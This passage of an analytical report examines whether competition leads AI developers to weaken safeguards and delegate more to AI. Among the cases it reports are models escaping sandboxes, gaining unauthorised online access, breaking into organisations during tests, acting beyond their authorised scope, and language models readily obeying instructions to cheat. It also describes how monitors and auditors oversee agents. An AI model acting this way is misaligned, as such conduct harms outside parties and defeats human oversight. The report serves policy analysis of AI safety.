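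The result is weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient in that model is 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), just short of the usual standard for significance. It is also hard to tell who is copying whom. If one player keeps choosing Unsafe and the other follows, the follower's last choice will predict the first player's next one without having caused it.

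The evidence on falling behind is less consistent. In the simplest model, players who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe (0.106 per step, *p* < 0.1). In the fuller model, the coefficient is −0.238 (*p* = 0.113), and it becomes significant only when the model includes the player's first choice (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). Even then, it describes only what happens after both players have chosen Safe. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each situation:

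| Choices in the previous round | Without the player's first choice | With the player's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

Only the first row shows a clear association between being behind and more Unsafe play. After a player has chosen Unsafe, the estimated associations are negative.

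Race position is also hard to separate from temperament. Each Unsafe choice moves a player an extra half step, so the player who is ahead is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Comparing players who are ahead with players who are behind therefore partly compares bold people with cautious ones.

Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later (0.291, *p* < 0.05), though the estimate falls to 0.217 (*p* < 0.1) in the fullest model. Together, the predictors account for little of the variation from one round to the next.

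Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model similar to the earlier one, in which developers copy more successful strategies. They added a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, because many participants seemed to play that way. The model reproduces the pattern across the three risk levels, but this is weak confirmation because they chose its strategies after seeing the data and adjusted its settings to fit.

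### Why the race can't show the effect of competition

Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show what would have happened with more, less or no competition. Unsafe choices paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so many people might have made them even without a rival.

Copying a rival isn't necessarily a response to competitive pressure. A player who sees the other choose Unsafe may fear losing the prize, want to retaliate, or conclude that this is how people play the game. A condition without a prize for finishing first would help separate these explanations. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant, but they still recommend policies to reduce competitive pressure. Their data are compatible with that advice but give it little support.

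A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. Players could therefore protect themselves completely by always choosing Safe, but a careful AI developer could still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused.

If people share the risk, they might give up on caution because it no longer protects them, as in Tan's model, or they might try harder to cooperate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Most groups succeeded when the risk of loss was high, and most failed when it was lower. The players seem to have responded to the size of the shared risk, but they weren't racing each other for a prize.

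### Experiments that vary competition

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) report the largest experimental test of whether competition changes behaviour. They asked independent research teams to design online experiments on the question, each with a competitive and a control condition. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams finished, with 18,123 participants in total.

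In one design, participants received 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could earn more by lying. In the competitive condition, they also got a 70 pence bonus for reporting more than another participant. In a second design, people did a tedious computer task, with or without a £10 prize for the best performer out of 25, and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

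Competition made people behave slightly less morally on average. With the same analysis for every design, the effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027, *p* = 0.004). The teams' own methods gave almost the same result, −0.085. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the person who had competed would have behaved less morally about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

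The effect also depended heavily on the design. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of such designs. Competition had a statistically significant harmful effect in four of the 45 designs and a statistically significant beneficial effect in one.

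The average effect may be even smaller. Other teams had rated the quality of each design in advance, and the better-rated half gave no clear evidence of an effect. However, using only half the designs makes the estimate less precise, and quality ratings didn't predict the size of the effect overall. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between the two conditions, and excluding those designs shrinks the average to −0.066.

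This experiment is the best evidence here that competition itself can change what people do, because the participants who had to compete were chosen at random. But lying about puzzles is different from skipping a safety test, and an AI developer has far more to gain than 70 pence and more to lose if someone finds out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an AI company. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that competition makes people behave much worse in all circumstances.

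Experiments on contests come closer to measuring safety because they study risk-taking. According to a review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take greater risks when more of the reward goes to the winner or when they have little chance of winning. This fits the race models, in which splitting the prize equally can remove the reason to hurry. But the results depend on the contest's rules and on whether people have won or lost before. People in these experiments also usually risk only their own earnings.

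### Experiments on delegating to AI

Delegating can make people less honest even without any competition. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls, paying them more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program do it. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the program:

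| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. The same could happen in Hendrycks's story, where companies give AI increasingly vague tasks. A manager who asks an AI only for higher profits may get misconduct that the manager would never have ordered explicitly.

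AI systems were also more obedient than people. When told to cheat as much as possible, human assistants complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact rates may be out of date. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

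These results make delegation look more worrying, but they don't suggest that people are eager to delegate. When Köbis and colleagues made delegation optional, only about half of the participants chose it. In the later studies, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves next time. But the AI had no advantage at reading a die, so participants lost nothing by doing the task themselves. They might be more willing to delegate if the AI were much better than they were, or if they would otherwise lose customers to someone who used it.

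Delegating decisions to an artificial agent may even make people more cooperative in some settings. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had groups of six contribute to a common fund over ten rounds, with a 90% chance of losing their remaining money if the group missed its target. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, compared with 20 of 23 when participants chose or programmed an agent to play for them. One possible reason is that an agent sticks to its plan, while a person may stop contributing after feeling let down by the others.

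There were so few groups that two more successes among the human players would have nearly eliminated the difference. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves here too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that the agents' unequal earnings may explain this preference.

### Competition and delegation together

No published experiment seems to both vary how much competition people face and measure how many decisions they hand to AI, though several come close.

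*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants acted as competing firms and could let an algorithm set their prices. They delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Although the algorithm could collude to keep prices high, prices were lower with it than when people set them alone. Delegation might therefore sometimes increase competition. The experiment can't show whether competition also led participants to delegate, because they all had competitors.

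Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues varied competition, but they measured reliance on algorithmic advice. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices, some with an algorithm's help. Those paid for performance relied on the algorithm more than those on fixed pay, and they also performed better. The effects were similar under tournament pay, in which people compete for a reward, so competition seems to have added little to the effect of having money at stake. The extra reliance appears to have been sensible, and people still made the final estimate themselves.

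Incentives can reduce reliance too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with 180 people in which a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice. Competition could in principle increase or reduce reliance, depending on whether it rewards speed or accuracy.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

In one possible experiment, participants run small firms that process loan applications. An AI proposes a decision on each application and is wrong at a known rate. The participant can check the proposal, which takes time, or let the AI decide with no chance to veto it. Each wrong decision reduces a real donation to charity, so the harm falls on someone outside the firm.

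The researchers would randomly assign each firm zero, one or four rivals. Firms without rivals would get a fixed number of customers, while the others would lose customers to faster rivals. The researchers would mainly measure the share of decisions that people let the AI make without a veto. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, already uses a suitable distinction between an AI that advises, one that comments on the user's plan, and one whose actions the user can't stop.

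A rival also changes how much money a participant can make by delegating, and people might respond to the money alone. The experiment would therefore need another group with no rivals but the same financial penalty for being slow. If this group delegated as much as the firms with rivals, the lost income would explain the result, but if it delegated less, rivalry itself would matter. The total effect of having a rival is probably more important for a safety framework, but the comparison would help show whether measuring lost income is enough.

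Varying the AI's accuracy would also be useful. If people delegated more under competition even when the AI was equally accurate, competition would have an effect that a capability test doesn't measure. In a final stage, the researchers could remove the rivals and see whether people started checking again, first for free and then at a cost. This would test, on a small scale, the claim that delegation is hard to reverse.

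The race experiment needs a similar change, with some players competing for the prize and others receiving the same average reward regardless of who finishes first. In half the races, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, to represent a shared catastrophe.

Either experiment would have to be large to detect an effect as small as the one Huber and colleagues found. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each would need about 2,100 independent participants per condition, and more if rivals influenced each other. A single design could also give a misleading answer. If designs varied as much as those 45 did, researchers would need about 30 of them to detect the average effect reliably, even with unlimited participants in each. Detecting a larger effect of 0.3 standard deviations in a particular design would take only about 175 participants per condition.

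## How AI developers have acted under competition

AI developers have far more at stake than participants in experiments. Since 2025, they have repeatedly had to choose between stronger safeguards and faster progress. Some have loosened their own rules, citing competition as a reason. Some of the same companies have also stopped training runs, and one held back a model it had planned to release within weeks.

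### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, journalists reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Heidecke could be right even if the reports were accurate. A program can send a model thousands of dangerous requests overnight, which would take people weeks. But automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought of yet, because someone has to notice odd behaviour and follow it up. The length of a review doesn't show how much of this work a company has dropped.

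It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the shorter reviews, since better testing tools and smaller model updates would also be expected to shorten them. GPT-4 was ahead of its rivals when it came out, but by April 2025 several companies had comparable models. Over the same two years, testing tools improved and OpenAI began updating its models more often without fully retraining them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with these updates, alongside deeper reviews.

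### Competitor clauses

In the same month, OpenAI added the competitor clause to its framework. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked for similar provisions in developers' safety frameworks. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published such frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took rivals' models into account in some form.

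These provisions rely on marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. The result can depend on the baseline. Suppose criminals can already use one company's model to break into 100 hospitals a year. A second company then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, but having both models doesn't help the criminals break into any more hospitals. The second model is as dangerous as the first if the baseline is a world without AI, but it adds no risk if the baseline is the world as it is.

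Other industries also use marginal risk, but they rarely use a competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

The six companies' provisions differ a great deal:

- Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it extended this to cases where another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause.
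- OpenAI had no such clause in 2023. Under the 2025 version, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but can still adjust its security levels if comparable public models have weaker security.
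- Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model. A rival's equally capable model could therefore lower the rating.
- Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, which may include other companies' models.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly referred to weaker protections at other developers. All three adopted or broadened their wording between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI justify it by arguing that strict safeguards on their own models achieve little once a similar model is available without such safeguards. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason.

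### How successive adjustments could lower safeguards

For misuse, that argument holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker may use the best-known model, for example, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

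The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on the users themselves. If a rival's poorly protected model gives dangerous medical advice to 5 million users, and a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed rises from 5 million to 105 million. The risk of losing control also increases with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

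OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a downward spiral, provided companies can see each other's safeguards accurately. The company with the weakest safeguards could not cite a less protective rival to justify weakening them, and every other company would have to keep stronger ones. But developers keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as removing dangerous material from training data, are hard to detect from outside, so a company can easily underestimate how protective its rivals are.

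Suppose companies A and B each block 90% of attempted attacks. Each underestimates the other by 10 percentage points and sets its own safeguards 5 points above its estimate:

| Adjustment | A actually blocks | B actually blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| A thinks B blocks 80% | 85% | 90% |
| B thinks A blocks 75% | 85% | 80% |
| A thinks B blocks 70% | 75% | 80% |
| B thinks A blocks 65% | 75% | 70% |

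After each company has adjusted twice, three times as many attacks get past B's safeguards as at the start, even though each believed at every step that it was the more careful one.

The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns of can happen without anyone making a mistake. If each release may add 5% to the existing risk, 15 releases can more than double it. Williams and colleagues point out that every company could reasonably judge its own contribution to be small.

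No company seems to have announced that it has used a competitor clause. Legal risk may be one deterrent, because a company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then weakened the safeguards would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. The clauses are good evidence that developers want room to respond to careless rivals, but weak evidence that they have already lowered safeguards because of those rivals.

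### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

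Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects the reasons that people at Anthropic gave for weakening a safety rule. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety rule. Kaplan had an incentive to give this explanation, since blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient.

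Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. An evaluator can err on the side of caution in a doubtful case if a positive test means a week of extra work, but has a strong reason to look for another interpretation if it means months without a new model while competitors release theirs.

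On this view, a strict pledge can make a company's measurements less reliable, and dropping it reduces some of the pressure on the people who do the measuring. But Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and reduced that pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for training wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Because they wrote this 19 months before Anthropic changed its policy, their prediction is somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

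The law did little to hold Anthropic to its pledge. California requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic had met this requirement with a separate and much thinner document. Even if Anthropic breached that document, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion at the time, so the fine would have equalled about 26 minutes of revenue.

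### Other disputed launches

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and wants stronger rules. She also accuses three other companies of not following their own frameworks:

- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, High for cyber capability but didn't clearly apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
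- Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered it, and later that it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model.
- xAI's framework, published in August 2025, barred any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

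If her account is fair, all three companies interpreted their rules in their own favour when they had a model to launch. But a monopolist eager for revenue might do the same, and none of these cases includes evidence that a particular rival made the company hurry.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence on the other side comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time:

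| Announced or reported | Developer | What it did | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Signs that Astra might be at the Critical cyber level, and the attack on Hugging Face in July |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | The same |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
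| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got past network restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying results in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's August measures also delayed research on cyber capabilities more generally. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that the work would stop for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to BusinessToday.

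*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack.

The September pause had a more obvious trigger. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the internet's address system on 20 September and gained limited online access. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt output from its research models within 35 seconds. Infocom, a Greek outlet, cites a TechCrunch report that other incidents also led to the pause, including unauthorised access to government websites.

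OpenAI later said this pause had a real competitive cost, though it published no figure. The cost may have been smaller than usual because OpenAI was already turning customers away, so it had fewer sales to lose by delaying its next model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, which suggests that he was worried about pausing alone.

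Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like an even larger sacrifice, because a model about to go on sale is much closer to earning money than one still in training, but the model's reported defect was a commercial problem as well as a danger. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in. Businesses don't want an agent that might, for example, pay invoices it was only asked to read. OpenAI also had other models to sell, since it released GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

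In late July, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. The Russian report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, adds that the Preparedness Framework stayed in force. Spreading safety work across teams might bring it closer to the people who build the models, or it might leave nobody with the time and authority to insist on a delay.

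### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is the most useful case for judging whether a developer will slow down without an immediate scare. In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei denied that an incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

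He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, it would be giving up half its lead.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were joining them. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, and might extend the release delay if it was not satisfied by January.

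Still, the delay probably cost Anthropic less than halting its business for six weeks would have. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's current models stayed on sale. Any lost revenue would come later, when the next model reached customers six weeks late. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, Anthropic gave up very little.

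Another commenter notes that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two stops add up to about three and a half weeks, although they affected different work. Anthropic may therefore have lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI. This fits the race models in which a developer can be more careful after a rival slows down.

Amodei also had a political reason for the delay. He presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of principles he wanted lawmakers to impose on every frontier developer. A company can more easily ask for such a law after voluntarily following some of it. In the same essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points", but he calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

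Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model, so it could evidently slow down without the promise. But a voluntary delay is harder for rivals to plan around than a binding commitment, because they have to guess how long the delay will last.

### Whether competition has rewarded better alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks competition has mostly made AI safer. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he accepts that companies are under pressure to release models quickly, but argues that the same pressure gives them strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

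Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI system puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and another AI scores the results. This gives developers a number they can try to improve, as they do with coding benchmarks. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, though Rinehart says xAI was "a different story altogether".

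He connects this to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies discover what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier. Someone who stops the process because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge needed to deal with that danger.

Rinehart's argument works best where the buyer is the one who suffers from a badly behaved model:

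| Harm | Who suffers | Would the buyer notice? | Would preventing it win customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | The buyer | Yes | Yes |
| A model flatters users instead of correcting them | The buyer | Often not | Perhaps not, since many people enjoy flattery |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Patients | Rarely | Only if buyers care about the developer's reputation |
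| A model in training breaks into another company | The other company | Only if someone discloses it | Only if buyers care about the developer's reputation |

Competition gives developers a strong reason to prevent lost files but much less reason to prevent attacks on outsiders, because the harm to outsiders is an externality. Alignment research may help with both, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also less likely to break into someone else's systems on its own initiative. It does less to prevent attacks directed by criminals, because an obedient model would follow their instructions.

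Reputation can fill part of the gap because customers and recruits may prefer a company known for safety. This works only when someone can trace the harm to its source. Hugging Face and the public learned whose agents had attacked it, but a hospital that loses its records to a criminal may never find out which model wrote the code used in the attack.

It is also unclear whether competition caused the improvement in 2025. Researchers may have solved problems they would have worked on anyway, or developers may have feared regulation. xAI competes in the same market as the others, so competition isn't enough to produce good alignment at every developer.

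Rinehart wrote in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict the trend he described, because a model can misbehave less often and still do more damage in total. If the rate of serious misbehaviour fell from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the number of tasks rose from 1 million to 50 million, cases would rise from 1,000 to 5,000, and a more capable model could do more harm in each. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models improve, and he leaves open whether correction can keep up with capability.

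### Why these cases don't measure the pressure

Every leading AI developer has close rivals, so none can be compared with a similar company that has no competition. OpenAI had less competition in early 2023 than in 2026, but its models were also far less capable then, and it used different tests. Anthropic and xAI seem to have behaved quite differently in the same market. This suggests that a company's leadership and culture matter, but it doesn't show how much pressure either company is under.

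A developer may also pause when competition is very strong. In the earlier example, a developer delays a release if its own share of the harm prevented is larger than what it would lose by waiting. A public incident can raise both the expected harm, because the developer has learned that its model can escape, and the developer's share of that harm, because courts and customers are paying attention. The developer may then pause even if its rivals are as threatening as before, though without rivals it might have paused for a month instead of 11 days.

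Five of the six steps in the table followed an incident or an alarming test result. The exception is Anthropic's November delay, though it came after a summer in which the company's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The six steps are good evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a developer from stopping. They are much weaker evidence that developers will stop for dangers that haven't yet caused an incident or shown up in a test.

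Almost all the evidence about motives comes from the companies themselves, and each had something to gain from the explanation it gave. Those explanations may all be honest, but dates and staff transfers are better evidence because employees and outside evaluators can check them.

Counting cases on each side doesn't help either, because some kinds of cases are more likely to become public than others. Developers usually announce it when they pause for safety, but they can drop a test without telling anyone. Journalists and campaigners, however, look for broken promises and have little reason to write about a launch that followed every rule.

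Better evidence may come from the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the case could bring out internal messages about why it released or delayed particular models.

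OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models, code, training data and researchers. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's description, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI changes its testing schedule when a rival launches a model.

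## How far firms and users delegate to AI, and whether competition causes it

An accountant who asks an AI what an unusual clause in an invoice means, and then pays the invoice herself, is using AI. If the AI prepares the payment and she approves it with a click, she is letting it act. If the AI pays without anyone reviewing the payment, she is letting it decide. The argument about gradual disempowerment depends mostly on the third case, but most published figures measure the first two.

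The line between the second and third is also blurry, because someone who approves 300 payments an hour isn't really checking them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, therefore define delegation by how much thought a person puts in. On their definition, someone delegates when they act on an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation. They think there isn't enough evidence to tell how common this is. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, say there are no comparable worldwide data yet on which tasks firms delegate or how often people override the AI.

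### Figures on use and automation

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that had rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau has since switched to a broader question about use in any business function, which gives higher figures that aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Both questions measure only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that asked a chatbot to edit a leaflet counts the same as one whose AI sets all its prices.

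Anthropic's data on its Claude models come closer to measuring delegation. They separate "augmentation", in which a person and the AI work on a task together, from "automation", in which the AI performs the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) gives the first results as 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

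These figures measure how much people let AI do, regardless of whether anyone checks the results. If a firm has Claude summarise 1,000 complaints a day, the summaries count as automated whether a manager reads all of them or none. The figure is higher for businesses partly because people connect software to an AI to avoid typing each request.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, and seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This may mean people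 review less of its work, but usage logs don't record whether anyone is watching. Anthropic later reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so approving every step would be a lot of work.

### AI research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August.

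The index uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working with no person involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic has thus let Claude act on a large scale, but says people were still involved in all the work it measured.

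Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A model might rate the work too generously, or miss help that people gave but didn't record. Anthropic also sells Claude as a capable worker and wants governments to take the pace of AI seriously, and a high figure helps with both.

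An outside assessment supports the general direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because METR measured speed, which could rise for other reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the conclusion hard for anyone else to check.

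Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

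Engineers also see what their own agents produce, so those 50 aren't the only human oversight. At Anthropic, people seem to mostly judge results while programs check the steps. A person may then notice a failed experiment, but is less likely to notice that an agent took a forbidden shortcut to make one succeed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

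### Human review of AI-written code

Software is probably the best place to look for unreviewed decisions, because programmers leave a record. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a "pull request", which colleagues can discuss and approve before someone merges it into the main version.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may come from a fairly small number of prolific people. "Fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once, had the lowest rates. By the end of the period,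 people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they already worked with less review than others.

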